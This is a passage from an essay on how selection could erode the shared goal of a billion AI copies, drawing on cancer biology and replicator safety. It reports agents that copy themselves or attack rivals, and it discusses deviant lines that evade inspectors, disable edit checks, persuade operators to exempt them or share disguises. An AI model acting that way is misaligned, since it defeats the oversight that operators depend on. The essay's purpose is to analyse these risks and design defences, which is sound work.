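| Fine for wrong answers | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 |
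| Charge for each token | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 |
| Random removal | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 |

In the second market, an average agent from the first round lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in its fifth round. Agents that wrote less lasted longer, and their prompts spread. Late prompts contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator". The model does arithmetic better when it writes out its steps, so accuracy collapsed along with the number of tokens.

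No agent decided to cheat. The researchers told neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts about the payments or the risk of bankruptcy, and they gave the agents no feedback. In eight of the ten runs with a charge for tokens, all 20 final agents descended from one founder, which never happened in runs that removed agents at random.

Accuracy rose somewhat under random removal, but the increase was not statistically significant. The rewriting itself may have favoured careful prompts. If so, in terms of Price's equation, selection against accuracy in the token market outweighed the push towards accuracy from faulty transmission.

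The researchers partly built this result into the experiment, because they paid for wrong answers and chose a task where brevity was known to reduce accuracy. But the charge for tokens is realistic. Operators of the billion instances might charge each team for computing time and pay it for every report it submits. Teams that skipped experiments would then survive longest, even though nobody meant to reward skipping them. The first market shows that selection can also improve the results operators want if they can check every answer, but checking is much easier for arithmetic than for medical research.

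Pilgrim and colleagues also discuss an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, in which agents could donate to each other. In each of ten generations, the better-scoring half survived and gave advice to newcomers. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but decreased among those built on GPT-4o. But the experiment had no version without selection, so these changes might have come from a bias in how each model wrote new strategies.

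### Imitation in large and small groups

Selection can also favour selfish conduct when users copy each other's choices of AI assistant. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users, who each chose one of three models and told it to act either for the group or for the user. The models had already written strategies for both instructions and turned them into code, which played three games. After each generation, every user compared results with a randomly chosen user and was more likely to copy that user's choices if that user had earned more.

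In the public goods game, each player either keeps one unit or contributes it. The software doubles all contributions and divides them equally among all players, so a contributor gets back half of their own unit in a group of four, but only about 0.03 units in a group of 64. In the disaster game, everyone benefits if at least half of the group contributes. In the shared resource game, heavy use leaves less for later rounds.

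The table shows the results after 2,000 generations, averaged over 100 runs. Welfare ranges from 0%, the worst possible total for the group, to 100%, the best.

| Game | Users who chose the group, in groups of 4 | Welfare | Users who chose the group, in groups of 64 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

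Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to selection between groups. A group of four is more likely than a larger group to consist entirely of cooperators by chance, and its members may do so well that others copy them. This agrees with the bacterial experiment that Rainey reported. It suggests that operators who choose what to copy based on results should compare small teams rather than huge ones.

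The players were anonymous and could not communicate or punish anyone. Half of the users also began with a selfish instruction, whereas the billion instances would all begin with the same goal. The experiment is therefore relevant to what happens after deviants have appeared, and only if loyal instances can't identify them.

### Agents that reproduce without being told to

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) let language-model agents control their own reproduction. The agents moved around a simulated grid, gathered energy, and died when it ran out. Their prompts listed the available actions, including producing an offspring for 150 units of energy, but set no goal. Where energy was plentiful, agents built on GPT-4o-mini reproduced anyway, and their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps.

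In another test, the researchers placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no way to get more. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83% of trials and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 50%, while Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared its energy in 83%. These percentages are imprecise because the published averages imply only six trials per model. When the prompt called the situation a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17%, so its behaviour depended heavily on how the researchers described the situation.

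Agents in the reproduction test copied themselves but hardly evolved. They used the same model, began with the same prompt, and had memories that lasted only three steps, so offspring had little to inherit that could distinguish one line from another. The test does suggest that some language models will copy themselves merely because they can. If the billion instances could start new instances without approval, a line might not need an unusual goal to begin multiplying.

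### Built-in variation and missing foresight

Almost all of these systems had a source of variation that the researchers chose or supplied.

| System | Main source of variation | What decided which variants multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| Virus RNA | Frequent errors by the copying enzyme | Speed of copying |
| Tierra | Random changes to memory, copying errors and unreliable instructions | Competition for memory and running time |
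| Soup of random programs | Programs that rewrote each other, usually with random mutations | Ability to overwrite other programs |
| Simulated market | A language model told to rewrite prompts "with variation" | Profit |
| Users who imitate | A 0.25% chance per generation of a random change of model, and the same for the instruction | Earnings compared with another user's |

These experiments show what selection does to inherited differences, but they are much weaker evidence of how often such differences would arise among AI copies. Ray wrote that there would have been no evolution without mutations at the start. He also doubted that ordinary machine code could evolve much, since nearly any change breaks it, so he designed Tierra's language to tolerate changes. Hintze's self-copying language models had the same weakness as ordinary code.

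Almost any sensible rewording of a plain-language prompt leaves a working agent. The agents in the simulated market used 1,751 different prompts, and every agent submitted an answer in every round. Prompts and memory files therefore give selection far more usable variants than program code does.

Variation can also continue after its original source is gone. In Tierra, Ray found that a sufficiently complex community kept evolving without deliberate mutations, because parasites made copying errors and moved pieces of code between programs. AI copies that borrowed each other's tools and notes might also keep changing, even if operators had eliminated every copying error.

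The largest difference between Tierra's programs and AI copies is foresight. A cooperator in Tierra couldn't check whether its neighbour was a cheater, and resistance to parasites arose only by chance mutation. AI copies could inspect a neighbour's files before handing over any work. They could also remove deviants fast enough to cancel the deviants' copying advantage.

Language-model agents are capable of this kind of reasoning, but the market experiment deliberately prevented it by hiding the rules, and the imitation experiment fixed every strategy in advance. None of these experiments combined a shared goal, a warning that selection might erode it, and the power to remove agents that deviated from it. The closest evidence is Papadopoulos and colleagues' study of ideas that spread between agents, in which a short warning stopped nearly all of the ideas.

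## What cancer shows about keeping many copies to one plan

Unlike these experiments, animal bodies have both a shared plan and the means to enforce it. A human body contains tens of trillions of cells, all descended from one fertilised egg and carrying almost the same DNA. Nearly all of them work for the body and leave no descendants outside it. Cancer develops when selection among these cells favours a line that multiplies in a way that harms the body.

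### How a cancer evolves

Nowell (1976), in *The Clonal Evolution of Tumor Cell Populations*, gave the founding account of this process. He argued that most tumours grow from a single cell and become more dangerous as selection acts on its descendants. With what researchers have learned since, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. A mutation partly frees one normal cell from the controls on its growth.
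2. The cell's descendants, called a clone, multiply faster than their neighbours.
3. Further mutations produce new variants. Nearly all die out, but occasionally one outgrows the rest of the tumour and replaces it.
4. Some variants escape the immune system, which kills many of the others.
5. Some cells enter the blood or lymph vessels, leave them elsewhere and start new tumours.

Cancer usually takes decades to develop. *Somatic mutations and clonal evolution in normal tissues and cancer development* (Yoshida, 2026) reports that cells often acquire the first driver mutation (one that helps a clone grow) early in life.

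Selection favours different traits as a tumour grows. Healthy cells display fragments of their proteins on their surface, and immune cells kill cells that display abnormal fragments. *Tumor initiation and early tumorigenesis* explains that a few abnormal cells provoke little immune response, so selection at first favours fast growth. Later it favours immune evasion, which tumours often achieve by losing the ability to display the fragments. A deviant line among the billion instances might likewise not need to hide until it was large enough for inspectors to notice.

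A tumour's make-up can change quickly as the cancer spreads. *Shared evolutionary trajectories underlying carcinogenesis and metastasis in biliary tract cancer* describes a patient with bile duct cancer in whom one subclone grew from 0.4% to 52.8% of the tumour as the cancer spread to an ovary, five months after diagnosis.

Nowell also observed that tumour cells tend to lose the structures they need for specialised work, and increasingly do little except multiply and invade. The virus RNA that lost its genes in a test tube changed in the same way. Among the billion instances, any line that got copied by means other than doing research could lose its research ability like this.

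Tumour cells also mutate more often than normal cells, which gives selection more variants to act on. *Homopolymer switches mediate adaptive mutability in mismatch repair-deficient colorectal cancer* describes bowel tumours in which repetitive stretches of DNA switch two repair genes on and off. Switching the genes off raises the mutation rate, and some of the resulting variants survive immune attack. A line of AI copies that disabled the checks on edits to its memory could benefit similarly. Most of the extra edits would be useless, but a few might help it evade inspectors.

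### Mutated clones in healthy tissue

Selection among cells is common in people who don't have cancer. In *Somatic mutation and selection at population scale*, Lawson, Abascal and colleagues (2025) used a method that can detect a mutation in a single DNA molecule to analyse cheek swabs from 1,042 volunteers. They estimated that the samples contained about 62,000 driver mutations. In older people, 10% to 20% of cheek cells carried one. The proportion can be even higher in other tissues. *From chronic airway injury to lung cancer* cites research that found driver mutations in 18% to 32% of the cells in sun-exposed eyelid skin.

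Most of these clones stay microscopic and never become cancers. Some may be no more dangerous than normal tissue, as a comparison of two genes suggests:

| Mutated gene | Cheek cells with a driver mutation, ages 65 to 85 | Head and neck cancers with a mutation |
|---|---|---|
| NOTCH1 | About 10% | 16% |
| TP53 | About 3% | 69% |

NOTCH1 mutations are nearly as common in healthy cheeks as in cancers, so Lawson and colleagues infer that these mutations help clones grow without making them much more likely to turn malignant. Mutations in TP53, a gene that normally helps to stop or kill damaged cells, are far more common in cancers than in healthy cheeks.

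Overseers of AI copies would therefore find many growing lines that do no harm, and they couldn't tell from growth alone which ones to remove. Biologists can distinguish the two kinds of mutation because they have sequenced many cancers, but the overseers of the first population of a billion instances would have no such record of past failures.

### How the body controls its cells

Bodies restrain their cells in several ways, and each has a rough counterpart among AI copies.

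| Control | What it does in the body | Counterpart among AI copies |
|---|---|---|
| DNA repair | Corrects most damage and copying errors | Comparing copied files with the original |
| Limits on cell division | Make many cells stop dividing after a certain number of divisions | A maximum number of successive copies in a line |
| Programmed cell death | Makes damaged cells destroy themselves | Instances that shut down when they find a fault in themselves |
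| Tissue structure | Confines a clone to a small area | Small teams that can't place copies in other teams |
| Immune surveillance | Kills cells that display abnormal proteins | Inspectors that delete deviant instances |

People who inherit a fault in DNA repair show most clearly why repair matters. Yoshida reports that one such fault, in an enzyme that proofreads new DNA, gives the cells lining the gut about seven times the usual number of mutations. People with this fault have a high risk of bowel cancer.

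How many times a cell can divide depends largely on the protective caps at the ends of its chromosomes, which shorten with each division. The enzyme telomerase can rebuild them, but many human cells make little of it. This limit stops a clone even if nothing has identified it as abnormal, but it also stops healthy cell lines.

Tissue structure slows the spread of mutant cells by keeping competition local. The lining of the colon consists of tiny glands called crypts. According to *Clonal biases dictate availability of colonic cancer driver mutations for transformation*, a mutant cell's descendants must take over their own crypt before they can spread further, which they do when that crypt divides in two. A line of AI copies confined to one team would face a similar delay, because it could gain little by outcompeting its teammates unless the team multiplied.

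Programmed cell death has a weakness, because it depends on machinery inside the faulty cell. The TP53 gene makes p53, a protein that triggers this self-destruction, and most human cancers have mutations in that gene. An AI copy instructed to shut down if it detects a change in its goal would have the same weakness, because the change might include ignoring the instruction. Immune surveillance and outside inspection don't rely on the faulty cell or copy to shut itself down.

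### Why several safeguards work better than one

A cell usually needs several driver mutations to become cancerous. Nunney (2022), in *Cancer suppression and the evolution of multiple retrogene copies of TP53*, gives a formula for an animal's risk of a particular cancer, which holds when the risk is small:

*p* = *C*(*ukT*)ᴹ.

*C* is the number of cells at risk, *u* is the chance of a given mutation at each division, *k* is the number of divisions per year and *T* is the number of years. The product *ukT* is therefore roughly the chance that a line of cells acquires one particular mutation in that time. Raising it to the power *M* gives the chance that the line acquires all *M* mutations it needs to become cancerous.

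The same calculation applies to AI copies if a line becomes dangerous only after several separate safeguards have failed. Suppose each safeguard has a one in a million chance of failing permanently each time an instance is copied. Over a century of weekly copying, *ukT* is 5,200 divided by a million, or 0.0052.

| Safeguards that must fail | Dangerous lines expected among a billion instances after a century |
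|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 million |
| 2 | 27,000 |
| 3 | 140 |
| 4 | 0.7 |

Each additional safeguard reduces the number about 190-fold, so one more is enough to compensate for a population 190 times as large.

The formula assumes that the failures are independent and that a line doesn't spread until all the safeguards have failed. Growing clones break the second assumption. If the first failure lets a line grow to ten million instances, and each has a one in a million chance per week of the second failure, about ten instances a week will have both failures. Limiting a line's early growth is therefore valuable even if that growth is harmless in itself.

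### Peto's paradox

If every cell carried the same risk, large animals would get far more cancer than small ones. *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale* (Simons, 2025) illustrates this with a one in a million chance per cell, which would give an animal with 10,000 cells a 1% risk of cancer and one with three million a 95% risk. Longer lives should also raise the risk. *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)* (Lynch, 2025) gives a simplified formula from the epidemiologist Richard Peto in which risk is proportional to body size and to the sixth power of lifespan, so doubling the lifespan multiplies the risk by 64.

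Studies of people and dogs have found that larger individuals within a species tend to get more cancer. But humans have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long, and they don't get nearly as much extra cancer as those differences imply. This mismatch is called Peto's paradox.

In *Cancer risk across mammals*, Vincze, Colchero and colleagues (2021) tested whether larger and longer-lived species die of cancer more often, using records of 110,148 adult zoo mammals from 191 species. They estimated the share of deaths due to cancer from 11,840 post-mortem reports. The share ranged from zero in 47 species to 57% in the kowari, a small marsupial, but had little to do with size. In their model, doubling an animal's weight from one kilogram to two lowered its predicted cancer mortality from 3.82% to 3.71%. Risk rose somewhat with life expectancy, but neither the effect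 of weight nor that of life expectancy was statistically significant.

In 2025, Butler and colleagues claimed that there was no paradox, because they had found more cancer in larger species of mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians. Simons replied that the increase was tiny compared with what had been predicted. Prevalence rose from about 2.5% to 7% across a roughly 3,000-fold range of body mass. Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025) made the same objection in *Paradoxical indeed*.

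The exact relationship between body size and cancer is still uncertain. Dujon, Biro and colleagues (2025) reanalysed several sets of zoo records in *Towards a more robust comparative oncology* and found that in larger mammal species, malignant tumours were more common but deaths from cancer were less common. They warn that both estimates are imprecise, mainly because many species had only a few dozen post-mortems. None of these studies found that cancer increased nearly in proportion to the number of cells, so larger animals must have better defences against it.

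Some of the difference comes from how fast mutations accumulate. In a comparison of 16 mammals described in *From mice to humans*, long-lived species gained far fewer mutations per year than short-lived ones, so both ended their lives with similar totals. According to *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis*, this total varies only about threefold among mammals whose body masses vary 40,000-fold. Paniagua and Joyce (2026), in *Insights into a long life without cancer*, attribute much of the bowhead whale's cancer resistance to its unusually good DNA repair.

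Peto's paradox is encouraging for keeping a huge population of copies to one plan, because it shows that size alone doesn't make such a population stop cooperating. But whales and elephants evolved their defences over millions of years, because animals that died young of cancer left fewer offspring. The billion instances would have no such history. If operators tested their safeguards on a thousand instances and then expanded to a billion, they should expect a million times as many deviants unless they also improved the safeguards.

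### Extra copies of TP53 in elephants

The best-known example of such defences comes from elephants. *Potential Mechanisms for Cancer Resistance in Elephants* (Abegglen, Caulin and colleagues, 2015) examined records of 644 elephant deaths and estimated that cancer caused 4.81% of them, compared with 11% to 25% of human deaths. It also found that African elephants have at least 20 copies of TP53 in each set of chromosomes, while humans have one.

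To see whether this mattered, they exposed white blood cells to radiation and compared them with untreated samples. Radiation killed an additional 14.6% of elephant cells, 7.2% of cells from healthy people, and 2.7% of cells from people with Li-Fraumeni syndrome, who have one working copy of the gene instead of the usual two and a lifetime cancer risk of over 90%. This fits the idea that more copies make damaged cells more likely to die, although the elephant cells in this comparison all came from one animal.

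*TP53 copy number expansion* (Sulak, Fong and colleagues, 2016) found that the number of TP53 copies increased at about the same time as elephants' ancestors grew larger. It also showed that elephant cells needed the extra copies for their heightened response to damage. Mouse cells also became more sensitive to damage when the researchers added such copies.

Nunney doubts that selection for cancer resistance produced all these copies. Of the 19 extra ones, 14 can now encode at most 88 of the 390 amino acids in the elephant's full p53 protein. The pattern of duplications also fits drift, in which copies accumulate by chance. Nunney calculates that elephants needed only the equivalent of one or two additional tumour-suppressor genes, and accepts that one or a few of the extra copies may have provided some of this protection. *Elephant TP53-RETROGENE 9 induces transcription-independent apoptosis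 at the mitochondria* reports that one copy can trigger cell death, which supports that possibility.

The number of duplicate safeguards may therefore be a poor measure of protection. Twenty inspectors copied from the same file would probably miss the same disguise, so they could count as little more than one safeguard in Nunney's formula. Inspectors that used different methods would come closer to the independence the formula assumes.

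### What the controls cost

Controls on cell division also restrict the division that bodies need. Tissues replace worn-out cells by division, and wounds heal because nearby cells multiply and move into the gap. Cells that have permanently stopped dividing can't do this, and they build up with age.

In 2002, Tyner and colleagues reported on mice with an overactive form of p53. The mice developed far fewer tumours than ordinary mice, but they aged early, their wounds healed more slowly in later life, and their lives were about a fifth shorter. In the same year, García-Cao and colleagues gave mice an extra copy of the normal p53 gene, with its usual regulation. Those mice also resisted cancer but aged normally. The harm therefore seems to come partly from tumour suppression that is active when it isn't needed.

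The billion instances could face a similar trade-off. A limit on the number of successive copies would end the most knowledgeable lines of malaria researchers along with the deviant ones. In a parallel to healing, operators would want to start half a billion instances quickly if a fire destroyed half of the data centres, but strict checks on each one would slow the recovery. Relaxing the checks would give deviants their best opportunity to multiply.

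Treatment can also do harm. *Somatic evolution following cancer treatment in normal tissue* examined healthy tissue from 22 people with advanced cancer. In tissue exposed to drugs that act throughout the body, treatment had caused more than a quarter of the driver mutations. Operators who retrained every copy to remove one bad habit might likewise introduce others.

Because of such costs, evolution has not made cancer defences as strong as possible. Selection for these defences is also weak after reproductive age, when cancer has little effect on how many offspring an animal leaves. Bodies therefore show that controls can hold trillions of cells to one plan for decades, after which new bodies start from single cells, but not that the same controls could work for centuries in a population that never starts again.

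### Lines that outlived their bodies

A cancer normally dies with its host. To outlive the host, the cancer's cells must reach another animal and avoid rejection by that animal's immune system, as *Gene expression in soft-shell clam (Mya arenaria) transmissible cancer* explains. A few cancer lines have done both repeatedly. The parasitic line of Cape honeybees did something similar by entering the colonies of another subspecies.

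| Line | Origin | How it moves | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog venereal tumour | One dog, probably more than 4,000 years ago | Mostly mating | Several continents |
| First devil facial tumour | One female Tasmanian devil, probably in the 1980s | Bites | More than 90% of Tasmania |
| Second devil facial tumour | One male Tasmanian devil; discovered in 2014 | Bites | South-eastern Tasmania |
| Parasitic Cape honeybees | One worker; a known problem since 1990 | Workers enter other colonies | About 275,000 square kilometres |

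The dog tumour's cells are a surviving part of an animal that died thousands of years ago. *Transcriptomics of mussel transmissible cancer MtrBTN2 suggests accumulation of multiple cancer traits* describes how the dog tumour spread between continents, probably as people travelled with their dogs. *Transmission of canine transmissible venereal tumour between two dogs* reports that it is usually treatable and that it became rare in Britain when free-roaming dogs disappeared. Blocking its route between hosts was enough to control it there, even though it remained infectious.

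The devil tumours have been much more destructive. *In vitro competition between two transmissible cancers* reports that people first noticed the disease in 1996, perhaps a decade or more after it arose. It has since reduced some populations by up to 80%. *Tyrosine kinase targeting uncovers oncogenic pathway plasticity in Tasmanian devil transmissible cancers* explains that cells of the first tumour display fewer of the surface molecules that would reveal them as foreign. Low genetic diversity among devils may also have helped the tumour at the start, since its cells would have been less foreign to a new host's immune system.

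Researchers claimed in 2020 that the first tumour had stopped growing as an epidemic and was becoming a stable presence. In *No evidence that a transmissible cancer has shifted from emergence to endemism*, Stammnitz, Gori and Murchison (2024) rejected this claim because they found errors in the mutation data and the analysis.

Such escapes are rare. *No Evidence for Distinct Transcriptomic Subgroups of Devil Facial Tumor Disease (DFTD)* counts 11 species with known transmissible cancers, nine of them invertebrates, though the true number is probably much higher. But a deviant line of AI copies would move between hosts more easily than a cancer does. Its files would run on any suitable computer, and nothing would reject them as a body rejects foreign tissue unless the new host's operators had built such a defence. If many companies used the same model and the same inspection software, a disguise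 that worked in one company would probably work in the others, much as low genetic diversity among Tasmanian devils may have helped their tumour spread.

The Cape honeybees show that a line doesn't need to be defective to become a parasite. Each worker is healthy, and her line spreads because she reproduces in a colony whose defences don't stop her. An AI instance could likewise pass every competence test and still use another organisation's hardware to spread its own line.

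### Advantages that cells don't have

AI operators have three major advantages over the body. The first is exact copying. Cells in the lining of the mouth gain about 23 single-letter DNA changes a year, while operators can check that a copied file is identical to the original. This check protects the weights much better than the memories, which are supposed to change.

Inspection of AI instances can also be far more thorough than the immune system's inspection of cells. An immune cell detects only what other cells display on their surface, so a tumour can escape detection by displaying less. Operators can read every file an instance has, whether or not it cooperates, and shut down any instance with missing records. With enough computing power, they can do this for all billion instances. But they may not understand what they read. Traits passed on through training on apparently meaningless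 numbers could escape even a complete inspection.

Finally, operators can restore a population from a backup, whereas doctors can't replace a patient's body with last year's version. But a backup that is too recent will also contain deviants. Suppose a deviant line with a 10% copying advantage has reached a million members. Restoring every instance from a backup made a year earlier would bring back about 7,000 deviants. An older backup would contain fewer, but restoring it would lose more medical research.

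### Deviants that plan and share

A deviant AI instance might also do things a cancer cell can't, such as postponing its growth until inspections stop or learning how a safeguard works before encountering it. It might get around several safeguards at once, for example by persuading an operator to exempt its team from inspection. Nunney's formula would then overstate the protection, because the safeguards would no longer fail independently.

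Resistance to treatment can't spread between tumours in different patients either. Each tumour must evolve its own, which is normally lost when the patient dies. AI deviants could write their methods down for others to use. In the earlier example with about eight deviants at any time, a lasting disguised line appeared about once in 130 years if only the deviant that discovered the disguise used it. If the discoverer shared it with the other seven, the chance that at least one disguised line survived would rise from 18% to about 80%, and the expected wait would fall to about 30 years.

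Loyal instances can also share methods. An inspector that spotted a new way for disloyal instances to avoid detection could describe it to every other inspector within seconds, whereas one patient's immune system can't pass its ability to recognise a tumour on to another patient's.

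## Master copies and limits on who may copy

Bodies have another protection against deviant cells that does not depend on detecting them. Only eggs and sperm contribute to the next generation, so a tumour's mutations vanish when its host dies, except in the few transmissible cancers. Eggs, sperm and the cells that produce them are called the germline.

The operators of the billion instances could adopt the same principle. Instances would work and learn as before, but nobody would copy them. Every new instance would come from a master copy, a protected reference version that does no work itself.

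### Germline cells and body cells

Some animals set their germline aside very early. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, the germline is distinct after four cell divisions (Howe, Rink and colleagues, 2022, *Multicellularity in animals*). If researchers remove the germline's precursor cell from an eight-cell embryo, the worm develops normally but has no eggs or sperm, because no other cell can take over. In humans, the separation happens several weeks after fertilisation. Only a few major animal groups have a strict early separation, but they include vertebrates, molluscs and insects, which together make up most known animal species. Sponges, flatworms and many others keep cells throughout life that can become either body cells or germline cells.

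Germline cells also gain fewer mutations than somatic cells. *Differences between germline and somatic mutation rates in humans and mice* (Milholland, Dong and colleagues, 2017) compared new mutations in children with those in skin cells from a six-year-old boy, and did the same for mice. *Sperm sequencing reveals extensive positive selection in the male germline* (Neville, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared mutations in men's sperm with those in their blood.

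| Measurement | Germline | Body cells | Body rate relative to germline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, mutations per DNA letter per cell division | 3.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.66 × 10⁻⁹ (skin) | About 80 times |
| Mice, mutations per DNA letter per cell division | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁹ (skin) | About 70 times |
| Men, single-letter changes per year | 1.67 per single set of chromosomes (sperm) | 19.9 per double set (blood) | 7.6 times per letter |

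The yearly gap is smaller partly because the cells that make sperm keep dividing throughout adult life. Mutation rates also vary at least tenfold among human cell types, according to *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates*. Milholland and colleagues had to estimate how often the skin cells had divided, but their estimate would have to be more than 8,000 divisions too low to explain the difference.

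Even the germline changes, with about 71 new mutations per person according to *Similarities and differences in patterns of germline mutation between mice and humans*. Selection also acts within the germline. Neville and colleagues identified 40 genes in which mutations help sperm-producing stem cells outgrow their neighbours, and most of these genes are linked to developmental disorders or cancer risk in children. *Mutation timing, accumulation, and selection in the male germline shape inheritance risk* estimates that 0.35% of a man's sperm carry a known mutation of this kind at age 30, and 2.0% at age 60.

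A master copy can avoid this problem because reading a file doesn't change it. Each sperm comes at the end of a long chain of cell divisions, whereas operators can make a billion instances that are each one step from the same master. The population then resembles the hub that Allen and colleagues analysed. A change can take over only if it occurs in the master, in which case it is certain to do so.

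### The single-cell bottleneck

Humans and many other animals also begin each generation as a single cell, a stage biologists call a bottleneck. The bottleneck separates mutants from normal cells. As Howe and colleagues explain, a group that grows from one uncooperative mutant consists entirely of mutants, so it does badly against groups of cooperators.

Suppose 1% of the billion instances are deviant, and operators start new teams by copying running instances. If each team grows from one instance, 99% of the teams begin entirely loyal and 1% entirely deviant, and operators can identify the deviant teams by their poor results. If each team grows from 1,000 instances, nearly every team includes about ten deviants, so no team's results stand out.

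A clean start may not be enough if the copies mix afterwards. Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016), in *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, grew a fungus for 31 rounds and began every round from single-celled spores. Neighbouring colonies could fuse in eight of the lines, while a mutation prevented fusion in eight others. Spore production held steady in the lines that could not fuse but fell to about a third in those that could. The fusing lines had evolved cheats that invested little in shared growth and reduced their partners' output. When grown alone, one cheat produced about a sixty-fourth as many spores as its ancestor.

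The billion instances could have the same problem if they all started from a clean copy but then pooled their memories and shared credit for results. An instance that contributed nothing would look as productive as the others.

But bottlenecks aren't always necessary. Howe and colleagues describe laboratory flatworms that for decades have reproduced only by splitting in two, and that seem to function as well as strains that reproduce sexually. Open conflict among an animal's cells appears to be rare even where biologists would expect it, though few researchers have looked for it in such species.

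### Starting instances from a master

Before a new instance starts, software can check its files against the master by comparing hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from an entire file, and changing even one bit of the file produces an unrelated fingerprint. A 256-bit hash has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷, so a randomly corrupted file has a 1 in 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ chance of matching. Suppose computers made a trillion copies a second for ten billion years, and every copy was corrupted. That would be about 3.2 × 10²⁹ faulty copies, and the expected number that passed the check would be

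(3.2 × 10²⁹)/(1.2 × 10⁷⁷) ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁴⁸.

Accidental copying errors therefore don't threaten a population that checks its copies. Deliberate changes are harder to exclude, because someone who can alter the master might also replace the recorded hash. A digital signature makes this more difficult. The controller signs the hash with a secret key, and any computer can verify the signature with a matching public key, which can't be used to create new signatures. Data centres would then run only signed versions. A signature shows only who approved a version, and the approval could be a mistake. If a version turned out to be faulty, the controller could revoke its signature, and computers that checked for revocations would refuse to run it.

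Instances still change while they work, so their lifetimes matter. Suppose there are a billion instances, and each week one in a million becomes deviant and deviants leave 10% more copies than others. If operators copy running instances, deviants make up half of the population in a little over two years. If every instance instead lasts a week and is replaced from the master, there are only about 500 deviants at a time, and their copying advantage has no effect. With lifetimes of a year there would be about 26,000, but the number would still level off.

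Short lifetimes don't stop ideas that spread through messages. In the earlier example, a carrier met ten new instances a week and converted about half of them, so it would convert about five before it was replaced. The idea could outlive every instance that held it, as an infection can persist in a city where every patient recovers. Operators could stop the spread by replacing all instances at once and erasing their messages. They could also limit contact between instances until each carrier converted fewer than one other instance on average.

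A master copy that never changed would lose everything its instances learned. To keep some of it, reviewers could test the notes, tools and training data that instances propose, then sign a new version of the master that includes what they accept. Records of descent would show who wrote each change, who approved it and which version the writer was running. If reviewers discovered in week 60 that a harmful note had entered the master in week 40, they could return to the version from week 39. But every instance started since week 40 would have read the note, so the reviewers would have to recheck the work they had accepted over those 20 weeks.

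### Precedents in nanotechnology

Theorists developed several of these controls for microscopic machines that would build copies of themselves. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) explains that most early designs, starting with von Neumann's, carried complete plans for building another machine. A 1980 NASA study of a self-replicating factory on the Moon pointed out that the factory didn't need to carry its plans, since workers on Earth could send the instructions. In his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, Drexler proposed broadcasting instructions to molecular machines.

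In this broadcast architecture, one central computer holds the plans and sends each step to many simple constructors, which carry it out without storing it. A constructor that escaped would have no plans to follow. Freitas and Merkle call the design "inherently safe" for this reason, and add that it makes the constructors smaller and lets operators quickly switch them to a new product. They compare it to a living cell, whose nucleus sends genetic instructions to as many as ten million protein-building ribosomes.

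Another proposal, which Yudkowsky later discussed, was to encrypt the building instructions. In a 1991 newsgroup post, the biologist Tom Schneider praised the idea, which another reader had attributed to Merkle. Schneider treated it as error correction, but this kind of encryption makes a mutant fail completely instead of repairing its errors.

Freitas and Merkle also suggest a checksum, a simple relative of the hash, that would stop a machine from building anything if its instructions had changed. This check depends on machinery inside the faulty replicator, as p53 does in a damaged cell. They also advise against letting replicators learn from their surroundings, pass memories to offspring, or exchange information with other kinds of replicator, because these abilities help replicators evolve.

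A microscopic constructor doesn't need such features, but the billion instances can't cure diseases without learning and sharing what they learn. According to Freitas and Merkle, Drexler expected that making a mechanical replicator evolvable would take a separate and difficult effort, because mechanical designs are brittle. Agents that run on plain-language notes are much less brittle.

The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, turned these ideas into guidelines after a 1999 workshop that Drexler and Merkle attended. An early version recommended against replicators that can survive mutation or evolve, and Freitas and Merkle endorsed this advice in their book. The sixth draft, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006), suggests combining several controls, such as encrypted broadcast instructions and dependence on a fuel or substance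 that doesn't occur in nature. A comparable rule for AI would be to build models that can run only on special hardware their operators control.

Compliance was to be voluntary, with organisations scoring themselves from 0 to 5. Jacobstein acknowledges that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most such controls, and that a ban that is 99.99% effective leaves the technology to the 0.01% who ignore it. The guidelines record what careful designers recommended, but since nobody has built replicators of this kind, they can't show how well those recommendations work.

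### Proposals for controlling AI reproduction

*Robot Evolution*, a 2021 paper on the ethics of robots that evolve, proposes that robots reproduce only in a central facility. People there could count the offspring, limit how many the facility made each day, test them before release and stop everything with a kill switch.

In 2026, Müller and colleagues recommended a similar arrangement for AI. According to a summary by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they say people must keep "absolute and complete" central control over AI reproduction. They argue that partial control selects for whatever escapes it.

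That standard may be stricter than necessary inside a population that starts every instance from a master. An instance that evades inspection can't pass on its disguise by being copied, so selection under partial control has less to act on. The standard makes more sense for escape from the data centre. Müller and colleagues, in their reply to Boudry, cite a 2026 experiment in which AI systems exploited weaknesses in host computers to copy themselves without permission. A single lineage that escaped this way could reproduce where the controller's signatures and revocations had no effect. The broadcast principle offers some protection, because an instance that can't read its own weight file can't simply send it elsewhere.

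Rana and Singh propose more detailed rules. They would require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records for prompts, memories, tools, adapters (small add-ons to the weights), merged models, reward models (which score answers during training) and deployment settings. Before release, developers would also have to meet these conditions:

- The system can't acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision.
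- Every variant has a signature that its developer can revoke.
- Agents run in isolated environments, and independent logs record their high-risk uses of tools.
- The system passes shutdown tests, planned in advance, under unfamiliar conditions.

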